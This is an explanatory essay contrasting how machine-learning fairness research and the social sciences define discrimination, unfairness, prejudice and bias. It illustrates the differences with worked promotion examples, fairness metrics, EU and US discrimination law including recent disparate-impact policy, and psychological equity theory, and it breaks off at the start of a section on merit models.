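# Discrimination and unfairness: how machine-learning fairness researchers and social scientists use the same words differently

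## What the four words mean in each field

Fairness in machine learning, or FairML, is the research field that defines, measures and tries to ensure fairness in systems that learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. Many of these systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied unequal treatment for much longer. The two literatures share the words discrimination, unfairness, prejudice and bias, but use them differently. People mix such terms freely in everyday speech, as Lindemann (2026) observes in *The process of racial discrimination*, while social scientists give each its own meaning. FairML researchers use the terms more loosely. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that FairML papers often use "fairness", "bias"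 and "discrimination" interchangeably. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) had already complained in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

Five promotion decisions at an imaginary firm show where the meanings differ. In the first, a manager rejects a woman because he dislikes her ethnic group. A second manager knows little about a male candidate and rejects him based on the average record of his group. A third promotes his nephew over a better colleague. In the fourth decision, the firm relies on a test with a lot of random error, and the weaker of two candidates scores higher. In the fifth, a candidate wins promotion on her performance record, which is accurate, but she went to good schools and her rival went to bad ones.

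| Decision | Would many social scientists call it discrimination? | Would they call it unfair? | Would a comparison of group rates detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of her ethnic group | Yes | Yes | Usually, if it happens often |
| His group's average | Yes | Usually | Usually, if it happens often |
| The nephew | No, unless the habit shuts out a group | Yes | Not if relatives come evenly from all groups |
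| The noisy test | No | They disagree | Not if the errors fall evenly |
| The unequal schools | They disagree | Many would | It depends on the rate |

The last column applies only to patterns across many decisions, because a single promotion has no rate to compare. A comparison of groups therefore can't detect one act of open hostility towards one woman.

### The attitude and the act

Only the first of these decisions requires prejudice, which is a negative attitude towards a group. Discrimination is the act of treating people worse because of their real or perceived group membership. *The Sociology of Discrimination* (Pager and Shepherd, 2008) distinguishes discrimination from prejudice, stereotypes (beliefs about a group) and racism (an ideology), and does not assume that discrimination has a single cause.

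Prejudice and discrimination can each occur without the other. A prejudiced manager may treat workers fairly because he fears the law or his superiors. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the "unprejudiced discriminator", who, in Lindemann's account, may be conforming to the norms around him. Pager and Shepherd cite one study, based on interviews with employers, in which businesses where many managers complained about black workers' motivation were more likely than others to hire black men.

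Economists classify discriminatory acts by motive. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike of a group, and in Gary Becker's theory an employer will accept a loss to indulge that dislike, such as by passing up the better worker. Statistical discrimination occurs when a manager has too little information about a person and relies on a group average instead. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, trace one family of statistical discrimination models to the economist Edmund Phelps and describe two ways the unequal treatment can arise.

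A numerical example shows both. Suppose a test is informative but imperfect, so a sensible employer's estimate of a candidate gives 60% weight to the candidate's own score and 40% to the average of the candidate's group. Two people each score 70. If one group averages 60 and the other 50, the employer's estimates are 66 and 62, and the candidate from the lower-scoring group loses despite having the same score. This can happen even if the groups don't differ in ability. Suppose both average 60, but the test is a poorer guide for one of them, so the employer gives individual scores in that group a weight of only 30%. The estimates for two people who score 70 are now 66 and 63. Strong candidates from the group that the test measures less well lose, but weak ones gain, since a score of 50 leads to an estimate of 57 instead of 54.

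That calculation does not involve dislike, but Patty and Penn point out that this makes the results no less harmful. Yet philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with the practice when the averages are accurate. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of an employer who reads that smokers work less hard and so rejects a smoker in favour of a less qualified non-smoker. The reasoning is the same as in the promotion case, but smoking does not raise the same concern as race or sex. Saying that the employer should have treated the applicant as an individual does not quite solve the problem, because a test score is also a generalisation, based on how other people with that score went on to perform.

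### Where the social scientists themselves divide

The nephew's rival lost for a reason unconnected with merit, meaning whatever quality the firm treats as earning the promotion, and she could have belonged to any group. The decision was therefore unfair in the wide sense, a breach of what people are owed in a distribution or a procedure, but it wasn't discrimination in the usual sense. But a firm that regularly promoted nephews could end up discriminating, as firms can when they hire through employees' referrals. Lindemann counts such hiring as a form of institutional discrimination because it favours people inside existing networks at the expense of people with migration backgrounds, even though nobody may intend that.

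Unequal schooling is harder to classify. *Defining Discrimination*, a chapter of a 2004 National Academies report for researchers who measure racial discrimination, defines discrimination as treatment on the basis of race, and also treatment on other, inadequately justified grounds that disadvantages a racial group. The chapter traces the effects of discrimination by estate agents, which leads to segregated neighbourhoods. Because local taxes pay for the schools, the quality of education then differs between neighbourhoods, and years later this affects people's work. A court can hold the agents liable for the housing discrimination, but no legal mechanism assigns blame for the later losses.

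The manager at the end of that chain only read an accurate record. On a narrow definition, he did not discriminate, and the candidate's disadvantage is structural injustice, which is produced by institutions, places and policies and can persist without a prejudiced decision-maker. Small and Pager (2020) prefer a broader definition in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*. They urge economists to study institutional discrimination alongside taste-based and statistical discrimination, and argue that in institutional cases a present-day actor's decision to discriminate can be irrelevant. Two social scientists could therefore agree on the facts of this promotion and still disagree about whether to call it discrimination.

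The disagreement about the noisy test is over the word "unfair". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person or group fares beside another, from non-comparative ones, about getting less than one was due. An inaccurate or obscure procedure can cause a non-comparative complaint. The stronger candidate has a good complaint of this kind because the test misjudged her, and it would stand even if the test misjudged everyone equally often. But some scholars reserve "fairness" for comparisons and would call her complaint a matter of justice, while others might attribute the result to bad luck.

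### Telling apart, and two kinds of bias

"Discriminate" originally meant to tell things apart, with no suggestion of wrongdoing. That sense survives in machine learning, where a classifier's job is to tell cases apart. A lender's model discriminates well if a randomly chosen borrower who will repay nearly always gets a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who will not. If that happens only half the time, the model is no better than guessing. The firm's noisy test is flawed because it discriminates too little in this sense.

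Patty and Penn use the neutral sense when they write that it is acceptable to discriminate between people on permissible traits, such as education, but potentially not on sensitive ones, such as gender. *Framing effect method in vaccination status discrimination research* quotes a dictionary definition that combines the old sense with the moral one: making a distinction for or against someone based on their group "rather than on individual merit". A reader of both literatures has to work out each time whether "discriminates" is meant as praise or as an accusation.

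"Bias" can mean statistical bias, which is systematic error in an estimate and implies no moral judgement. It can also mean social bias, a systematic tilt, for or against a group, that people judge to be wrong. Grazioso and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. For the moral sense, they follow an older definition by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in which biased computer systems systematically and unfairly disadvantage some people in favour of others.

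Neither sense implies the other. An appraisal form that adds two points to everybody's score is statistically biased but doesn't change the ranking. The noisy test has no statistical bias if its errors average zero, even though it led to the wrong promotion. The badly schooled candidate's performance record is accurate, so a statistician would find no bias in it, while a sociologist might say that the social bias entered years earlier. An engineer who calls a model unbiased and a critic who disagrees may both be right.

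### How FairML sets up the problem

A FairML researcher would turn the firm's promotions into a table with one row per candidate. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), a textbook of the field, describes such a table with four symbols. X stands for the features, or what the firm knows about a candidate, such as test scores, years of service and past appraisals. A is the sensitive attribute, a recorded characteristic such as sex or race that divides the candidates into groups. Y is the true outcome, here 1 if the candidate would do well in the higher post and 0 if not. Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the system's prediction of Y from X. The system learns to make this prediction from earlier candidates whose outcomes the firm knows. For simplicity, suppose the firm promotes every candidate with Ŷ = 1 and no others.

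Deleting A from the data rarely stops a system from inferring it. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can predict it fairly well.

Y has more moral significance than the notation suggests. The textbook says it gives "a sense of merit", because it separates the people with a good claim to the post from the rest. If the firm fills in Y from the hostile manager's appraisals, his hostility becomes part of the definition of a good candidate. The firm does not observe the true Y when it decides, and may never learn it for the people it rejects.

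Much machine-learning fairness research uses three criteria, each of which requires some rate to be equal across groups. In the formulas, P stands for a probability or share, the vertical bar means "among people with", and a and b are any two groups. The numerical examples are from Grazioso and colleagues.

Demographic parity is the condition that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

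P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A bank that grants its premium credit line to 15% of applicants from one group must grant it to 15% of applicants from every other group.

Equal opportunity leaves out the unqualified, and requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of acceptance:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A diagnostic system that misses 10% of the sick people in one group and 40% in another violates the requirement that miss rates be equal across groups.

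Predictive parity is the condition that a positive prediction is correct equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

A hiring system violates it if 80% of the people invited to interview from one group would succeed in the job, but only 50% of those invited from another would.

Equal opportunity and predictive parity are easy to confuse. Patty and Penn suggest telling them apart by thinking about who would care about each. A qualified applicant wants to know how often qualified people get the job, which is the rate used in equal opportunity. An employer wants to know how often the people it hires turn out to be qualified, which is the rate used in predictive parity. The two can conflict when base rates differ, meaning a larger share of one group has the outcome in question. A well-known dispute over criminal risk scores was about this conflict.

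Some invented figures show what the criteria would detect at the firm. Groups a and b each have 100 candidates. In every row but the last, 30 candidates in each group would do well in the higher post.

| What the firm does | Promotion rate, a and b | Share of good candidates it promotes, a and b | Share of its promotions that turn out well, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes all 30 good candidates from a, but only 15 from b, out of dislike | 30%, 15% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
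| Promotes 30 from each group, including 10 relatives who will do badly | 30%, 30% | 67%, 67% | 67%, 67% |
| Promotes 30 from each group by a test that is noisier for b | 30%, 30% | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% |
| Promotes every good candidate, but schooling has left 40 in a and 20 in b | 40%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The hostile managers in the top row satisfy predictive parity. Everyone they let through from the group they dislike does well, so a firm that checked only the success rate of those let through would find nothing wrong. Where the test is noisier for one group, demographic parity holds even though good candidates from that group lose out. Checking for equal opportunity reveals this problem. Barocas and colleagues write that satisfying one criterion "permits blatantly unfair solutions".

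The row with the relatives matters most for the vocabulary. Ten good candidates in each group lost a promotion to somebody's nephew or niece, yet all three criteria hold exactly. A test whose errors fell evenly on both groups could produce the same figures. Because the harm is equal in both groups, comparing them cannot reveal it, however much data the firm collects.

The schooling row fails only demographic parity, and the figures do not show why 40 people in one group and 20 in the other would do well. Possible causes include unequal schools and discrimination at an earlier stage. According to the National Academies' chapter, differences in outcomes are not in themselves direct evidence of discrimination, and Grazioso and colleagues say the same of statistical disparities. If the quality of schooling varied with social class and the firm recorded only sex, even this gap might not appear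 in the table.

The vocabulary of FairML has changed, though these comparisons have remained central. Binns recalls that early researchers called their work "discrimination-aware" and that "fair" came later. The change may seem trivial to computer scientists, but philosophers have written at length about the difference. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering and found that all of them define fairness as the absence of bias or discrimination in outcomes. The 25 human sciences papers they read focus more on structural inequality and power.

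The contrast already seems inexact. Barocas and colleagues call the absence of discrimination only "one way" to construe fairness, and they spend a chapter on whether automated decisions are legitimate at all before they turn to groups. Sociologists of institutional discrimination, meanwhile, apply the word "discrimination" to much of what others would call unfair circumstances. Still, the definitions and the arithmetic suggest a rough but testable translation: what FairML calls "unfair" is approximately what many social scientists call "discriminatory", while the social scientists' own "unfair" also covers wrongs, like the nephew's promotion, that a comparison between groups can miss entirely.

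## What published definitions show

If the rough translation is right, published definitions should reflect it. FairML papers that define "unfair" should do so in terms of groups, and social scientists should reserve "discrimination" for group treatment but use "unfair" more broadly. These definitions are limited evidence, however. A quotation shows that someone used a word in a certain way, but it can't show how common that usage is, because a determined collector can nearly always find another example. It also can't show that the usage misled anyone. Authors don't always keep to their own definitions either, so the cases they go on to describe are often more informative.

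### Definitions in machine-learning papers

In an often-repeated definition, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) describes fairness in decision-making as the "absence of any prejudice or favoritism toward an individual or a group" because of inherent or acquired characteristics. In 2026, Grazioso and colleagues still gave this as the common definition in the technical literature.

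Read literally, the definition is broad enough that it would cover a manager who promotes his nephew, because it mentions individuals and includes favouritism as well as hostility. But the survey's next sentence narrows it by describing an unfair algorithm as one whose decisions are "skewed toward a particular group of people". The opening examples are also about groups. They include court risk scores that were higher for black defendants, a beauty-contest program biased against darker-skinned entrants, and cameras that too often reported Asian people as blinking.

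"Prejudice" also has a different meaning here. Social psychologists use it for an attitude, which software does not have. Mehrabi and colleagues describe an algorithm that delivered adverts for jobs in science and engineering. The campaign was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw the adverts because young women are a valuable audience and cost more to reach. The survey calls this delivery discriminatory despite the neutral intention. This outcome doesn't require anyone to dislike women, so "prejudice" in the definition seems to mean little more than an unequal result.

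*Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter in the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, states that it uses "unfairness" and "discrimination" "roughly synonymously". It adds that neither word has an overarching definition and that it will name a specific criterion wherever possible. This convention applies only to that chapter and should not mislead readers who notice it.

Even so, one of the chapter's examples requires distinguishing unfairness from discrimination. The chapter counts arbitrariness as a type of unfairness and illustrates this with a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana. In the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost a game, judges imposed sentences 7% longer on average. The whole effect came from judges who had attended the university. A white teenager sentenced that week could reasonably have complained of unfairness, although nobody had singled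 out his group. The increase was larger for black defendants, so some of them could have complained of discrimination as well.

Grazioso and colleagues observe that their field mixes up its terms, and they distinguish three of them. They treat discrimination as a legal concept that varies between legal systems, bias in the moral sense as one possible cause of discrimination, and fairness as the most contested of the three. Yet their abstract describes unfair systems as "characterised by a prejudice towards specific individuals or groups", which conflates unfairness with prejudice, two of the words that social scientists most want to keep apart.

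*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) finds that scientific papers tend to use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably, and turns to international technical standards to separate them. The standards define bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which does not imply wrongdoing. A program that sorts offenders into likely and unlikely reoffenders needs bias in this sense to do so. The same standards describe fair treatment as respecting established facts, beliefs and norms and not resulting from "favoritism or unjust discrimination". This covers more than comparisons between groups, so promoting a nephew out of favoritism would be unfair even if no group were disadvantaged.

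The phrase "unjust discrimination" implies that some discrimination is just, and *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models need more of the just kind. The paper uses "discriminate" in the neutral sense of differentiating between groups, and criticizes FairML for often treating all such differentiation as unfair. It therefore refers to "desired" group discrimination, a phrase that would surprise most sociologists. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, and a synagogue looking for an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A model that treats everybody alike will get both facts wrong.

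They also gathered 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models from four earlier reviews and a literature search that ended in July 2024. In 32 of the 37, the ideal was to treat groups the same. In one of these, for example, a model should be equally willing to go on a date with people of any age or gender. Only three benchmarks required a model to distinguish between groups and also made clear whether they were testing facts or values. This count is better evidence of the field's habits than any single definition, although it covers only one kind of test and they classified the benchmarks themselves.

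### Definitions in the social sciences

Economists build merit into the definition of discrimination. *No matter what the name, we're all the same?*, a study of ridesharing, takes its definition from the US National Research Council, which says discrimination occurs when members of one group receive different, usually worse, treatment than members of another group "with identical productive characteristics". The definition therefore doesn't cover different treatment of candidates who differ in productivity. Equal opportunity is the FairML criterion closest to this definition, because it compares only people who would do well. Demographic parity is much further from it, because it takes no account of qualifications.

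According to the same study, social psychologists treat discrimination as one of three biases against people outside one's own group. Prejudice is the emotional bias, stereotyping is the cognitive one and discrimination is the behavioural one. Prejudice can exist without a stereotype, as when a person dislikes a group without knowing even the most superficial reason why. Bias here is the general category that includes discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues treat bias as a possible cause of discrimination, and the technical standards treat it as morally neutral, so "discrimination is a form of bias" means something different under each definition.

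In a sociological definition, Verhaeghe, Fernández-Reino and Di Stasio (2024), in *Explaining and comparing ethnic and racial discrimination*, describe discrimination as "unequal and unfair treatment of people because of their (perceived) ethnic or racial origin". Unfairness is the broader idea here, and the reference to origin identifies which part of it is discrimination. This fits the translation well.

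Because the definition includes the bracketed "perceived", it also counts as discrimination an employer's rejection of a man he wrongly believes is Roma. But in a FairML table, the man's sensitive attribute might correctly record that he belongs to the majority. His rejection would then lower the majority's acceptance rate, so comparing the groups' acceptance rates would make the employer look slightly fairer to Roma applicants than the employer really is.

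None of these definitions requires a motive, and *Ethnic and gender discrimination in the private rental housing market in Finland* classifies discrimination by its form instead. Refusing a tenant because of ethnicity is differential treatment, while refusing on grounds that look neutral may be disparate impact if it reinforces a minority's disadvantage.

Housing researchers have gone furthest in separating the discriminatory act from the attitude behind it. *Introducing a vignette experiment to study mechanisms of ethnic discrimination* divides taste-based discrimination by letting agents according to whether the taste is the agent's, the owner's or the neighbourhood's. An agent who has nothing against minorities may still turn a family away because the owner asked for no minorities. The study classes going along with such a request as an intention to discriminate, which comes before the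 act itself. *Personally, I feel sorry, but professionally, I don't have a choice*, a study of discrimination against Roma tenants, points out that field experiments typically record only whether somebody gets a call back, so they have trouble showing why an individual discriminates. Researchers in this tradition call treatment discriminatory before they look for the motive behind it.

Some social scientists use "discrimination" much more broadly. *The impact of multiple discrimination on labor misallocation of China* cites the International Labour Organization, which counts as discrimination any distinction, exclusion or preference on listed grounds, including political opinion and social origin, that "has the effect of" impairing equal opportunity or treatment at work. The study lists the main forms of discrimination in China's labour market as age, gender, education, occupation and *hukou*,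 the household registration that affects access to public services and jobs. It includes education, although an employer who prefers graduates would probably say he was rewarding merit.

Institutional discrimination is disadvantage that an organisation's rules or routines produce, no matter who applies them, as in Lindemann's example of hiring through employees' contacts. Systemic discrimination usually refers to disadvantage that builds up across institutions, as in the chain from segregated housing through schooling to work. Writers don't strictly separate the two terms. Both include cases that a writer with a narrower definition of discrimination would call "unfairness" or "structural injustice", so a sociologist who uses them may find that "discrimination" covers nearly every case and hardly need a wider word.

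### Who says that "unfair" is wider

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) draw the contrast most explicitly, in an appendix to *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. They define discrimination as actions, practices or policies based on people's real or perceived membership of a social group, and unfairness more broadly as "any violation of principles of justice or proper treatment". They add that FairML research tends to measure discrimination, and argue that it should also measure the conditions in which people live. To support their description of the field, they cite thirteen earlier works, many of them surveys, including the one by Mehrabi and colleagues.

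Published definitions of discrimination also differ on which groups count. Standard accounts require a group to be socially salient, meaning that membership significantly shapes how people interact in important parts of life. Racial groups meet this requirement, but people born in March do not. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has challenged the requirement. If he is right, a firm that irrationally rejected everybody born in March might be discriminating against them, not just treating them unfairly in some other way.

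The appendix is weaker evidence about social scientists than it first appears. For the wide meaning of "unfairness", it cites Larry Alexander and Sophia Moreau, who both work on the philosophy of law. For discrimination, it also cites mostly philosophers and legal scholars, along with one social psychology review by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The social scientists quoted above define discrimination carefully, but none of them defines "unfair", and Verhaeghe and colleagues use it as an ordinary word that needs no explanation. The published definitions therefore support the claim that many social scientists tie discrimination to groups, but give much less support to the claim that they use "unfair" for ignored merit and arbitrary treatment. The best support for that second claim comes from philosophy.

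### What lawyers mean by discrimination

FairML took much of its vocabulary from law, which helps to explain why the field treats "fair" and "non-discriminatory" as close in meaning. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that "fairness" is not a specific legal term in the European Union and that the closest legal equivalent is "non-discrimination". An engineer who asks a lawyer whether a system is fair will therefore tend to get an answer about protected groups. Grazioso and colleagues say that group comparisons dominate FairML partly because they are easy to compute and partly because they resemble the reasoning in one kind of discrimination case, but they warn against treating the two as equivalent.

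European and American lawyers each divide discrimination in two:

| Legal term | What it covers | Does it require intent? | Can the decision-maker justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Treating somebody less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, on a protected ground | No | Only under exceptions written into the law |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A rule that looks neutral but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage | No | Yes, if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary |
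| Disparate treatment (US) | Treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic | Yes | Rarely |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral rule that harms one protected group disproportionately | No | Yes, if the rule is job-related and the business needs it |

The two pairs of terms differ over intent, though they look equivalent. A program that marks women down for being women, without anyone intending it, could count as direct discrimination in Europe but fits less easily under disparate treatment.

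Disparate impact is the concept closest to a fairness metric. American officials adopted a rule of thumb for it in 1978, known as the four-fifths rule, which compares the selection rates of two groups. In the notation of the previous section, with a as the more successful group, a selection procedure raises suspicion if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) < 0.8

Demographic parity requires this ratio to be exactly 1, so the rule is a looser version of the same comparison. Courts have questioned the threshold as arbitrary since the 1980s.

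The ratio leaves out the reasons for the imaginary firm's promotion rates. When hostile managers promoted 30% of one group and 15% of the other, the ratio was 0.5. It was also 0.5 when unequal schooling had left fewer strong candidates in one group and the firm promoted 40% and 20%. In either case, a court would ask for the reason. The firm could defend the gap that came from schooling by showing that its criteria predict performance in the higher post, but it would have no such defence for the hostile managers' decisions. When the test was noisier for one group, promotion rates were equal and the ratio was 1, so it would raise no suspicion. European courts can presume discrimination from statistics, and the employer must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

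Lawyers also limit discrimination to protected grounds, which are characteristics that the law lists, such as sex or ethnic origin. A sensitive attribute, by contrast, is whatever the dataset records about such a characteristic. EU data protection law has a separate list of specially protected information, which includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age.

Checking grounds such as sex and race separately can also miss disparities between combined groups. Suppose a firm promotes 10 white men, 30 white women, 30 black men and 10 black women, out of 100 in each group. Men and women then have the same promotion rate, 20%, and so do black and white staff, but black women's rate is a third of black men's. FairML researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering" and have methods for detecting it. According to Meding, it is still an open question whether the EU's highest court recognises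 such intersectional discrimination as a distinct form. FairML researchers may therefore have a broader idea of a wronged group than lawyers do.

Some treatment seems wrong even though it falls outside the lists of protected grounds. Dutch insurers, for example, charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) use this case to separate discrimination from "unfair differentiation". Unfair differentiation harms no protected group, but it may rest on a seemingly irrelevant criterion or a wrong prediction, or may deepen existing inequality. Their distinction is close to the one Tang and colleagues draw, and they reserve "differentiation" for the neutral sense, which Wang and colleagues call "discrimination".

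### The American retreat from disparate impact

The US government has been trying to remove one of these four terms, disparate impact, from use. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order making it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", on the grounds that it all but forces employers to consider race and "engage in racial balancing" (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025).

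According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the president told agencies to give enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases. He also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights says in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order misunderstands the law and pushed agencies to ask courts to lift injunctions the agencies had already won.

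Agencies have since carried much of this out:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule to eliminate disparate-impact liability from its regulations.
- In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional.
- In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
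- By October 2026 the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the 1991 amendment and the court precedents remain in force. A worker can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. But private citizens have been unable to sue for disparate impact under Title VI since 2001. That left enforcement to the government, which has now abandoned it.

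*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) quotes the June opinion's view that liability properly covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". On that reading, disparate impact is evidence of intentional discrimination rather than a kind of discrimination itself. The social-science definitions do not require intent, so federal officials and sociologists now disagree more sharply about the word "discrimination" than FairML researchers and sociologists do. "Equality of opportunity", which appears in the order's title, also has conflicting meanings. In FairML, checking for equal opportunity between racial groups means recording race and comparing acceptance rates, which is close to what the order's supporters want employers to stop doing.

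### Fairness without groups

The claim that FairML reduces unfairness to discrimination runs into trouble with individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised in 2012. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision the condition is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where p(x) is the chance that the system accepts person x, and d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how much x and y differ in ways that matter to the decision. The formula contains no sensitive attribute.

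Suppose the nephew and his better colleague differ by 0.1. If he is certain of promotion and she has no chance, their probabilities differ by 1, which violates the condition. A comparison of group rates could miss this case. But the condition limits only the size of the difference in probabilities, not its direction, so it does not guarantee the better candidate a higher chance. A firm that gave the nephew a 55% chance and his colleague 45% would satisfy it.

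Someone also has to choose d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that this was the crux of their approach, and Grazioso and colleagues connect it to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's older remark that "treat like cases alike" is empty until we know which likenesses are relevant. A family firm that counted kinship as relevant could declare the nephew's promotion fair. Individual fairness can therefore take merit into account, but its mathematical definition doesn't specify what counts as merit.

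Procedural fairness is a less clear exception. Some FairML researchers model causes to study how a decision came about. According to Tang and colleagues, they usually ask what would have happened to somebody if a protected feature, such as race, had been different. That question is about procedure, but it is still about discrimination. In a smaller body of work, including an earlier paper by Tang and others, researchers look for every objectionable step in the process, whether or not it starts from a protected feature.

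An admissions program from the 1980s shows that a decision can be procedurally fair and still discriminatory. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how an employee of a British medical school wrote the program to reproduce earlier human selectors' decisions while removing the inconsistencies between selectors. He studied several years of their choices and, to match them, gave negative weights to being female and to being non-white. The program applied the same rule to everyone, so it was less arbitrary than a panel whose members disagreed, but the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally. Whether the program was individually fair depends on d, the measure of similarity. It fails if d leaves out sex and race, but could pass if somebody copied the selectors' prejudices into d as well.

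## Arguments and models about merit

Published definitions give little support to the claim that social scientists, and not only philosophers, use "unfair" for wrongs unrelated to groups. Psychological theories of justice at work support it better. They concern what a person receives, what that person contributed or needs, and how the decision was made, none of which requires sorting people by sex or race.

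### Fair shares and fair procedures

Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, proposed what psychologists call equity theory. A worker brings inputs to a job, such as effort, training and seniority, and receives outcomes, such as pay and status. He then compares himself with somebody else, usually a co-worker. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, summarises the theory as a comparison of two ratios. The worker feels that the exchange is fair if

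own outcomes / own inputs = the other's outcomes / the other's inputs

Suppose two clerks each earn £500 a week, but one works 50 hours and the other 40. The first gets £10 an hour and the second £12.50, so the first has a grievance. Adams expected the second to feel uneasy too, though he thought people tolerate more overpayment than underpayment because they can attribute overpayment to good luck. The pay would be inequitable even if both clerks were of the same sex, race and family background.

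Equity theory describes feelings, however, and those feelings may depend on group membership. Adams includes sex and ethnic background among the inputs, because some people expect a return for them. He mentions bank clerks born in Paris who were dissatisfied because they earned the same wages for the same work as colleagues from the provinces. They thought their Parisian breeding deserved extra pay. Similarly, a man may feel inequity when he works under a woman. In such cases people resent the absence of discrimination, so a worker's sense of unfairness doesn't prove that anybody wronged him.

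What counts as an input also varies between cultures. In the Japanese factories that Adams describes, pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and very little on output. Paying more to people with larger families resembles dividing things up by need, a principle that the psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished from equity and equality. According to Colquitt, researchers usually see equity as the most appropriate principle for organisations, but people can also consider equal shares fair when the aim is harmony, and shares based on need fair when the aim is personal welfare.

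The principles can conflict when three workmates share a £900 bonus. Dividing it by output might give them £450, £300 and £150. Equality would give each of them £300, and need might send most of the money to the one with a sick child. Whichever division they choose, somebody can object on another principle without mentioning a social group. Deutsch's *Justice and Conflict* gives four examples of disputes about fairness: a boy gets a smaller piece of cake than his brother, a job applicant suspects bias against her race, gender or ethnic group, a politician blames his defeat on stuffed ballot boxes, and a wife thinks her husband does too little housework. Only the applicant's complaint is plainly about discrimination, although a sociologist might see the housework dispute as part of a wider inequality between men and women.

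Gerald Leventhal's rules for fair procedures, as Colquitt lists them, include consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability and ethicality. A manager who marks more harshly on Fridays breaks the consistency rule. The imaginary firm's noisy promotion test is inaccurate, and if the firm allows no appeal, its decisions aren't correctable either. A manager who reads candidates' private messages behaves unethically, whoever the candidates are. The nephew's promotion violates bias suppression, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, describe as acting without self-interest. "Bias" here has another meaning, a decision-maker's personal stake in the result.

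Colquitt also describes a 1986 study in which managers recalled a particularly fair or unfair performance appraisal and wrote down the main reason for their judgement. Their reasons included consistent standards, the chance to challenge a rating, and ratings that reflected performance. None of the reasons Colquitt mentions involves comparing groups.

### Merit inside the fairness formulas

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that FairML accepts the decision-maker's idea of merit too readily. They say leading definitions treat fairness as the absence of discrimination between people of equal merit. In an earlier survey, *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) similarly described the field's goal as fair predictions "devoid of discrimination".

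Kasy and Abebe's model has four main symbols. W is the decision, 1 if an employer hires a candidate and 0 if not. M is merit, meaning whatever the employer cares about, such as productivity. A is the candidate's group, and c is the cost of hiring one person. W and M play the roles of Ŷ and Y in the earlier notation, except that M can be any number. The employer tries to maximise

μ = E[W × (M − c)]

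where E stands for the average over all candidates. Hiring somebody who would bring in 30 and cost 20 adds 10 to the total, while hiring somebody who would bring in only 15 subtracts 5. The employer can't observe M directly and has to predict it from the features X. If nothing else constrains the choice, the best policy is to hire everyone whose predicted merit exceeds the cost.

The model's main fairness condition is predictive parity:

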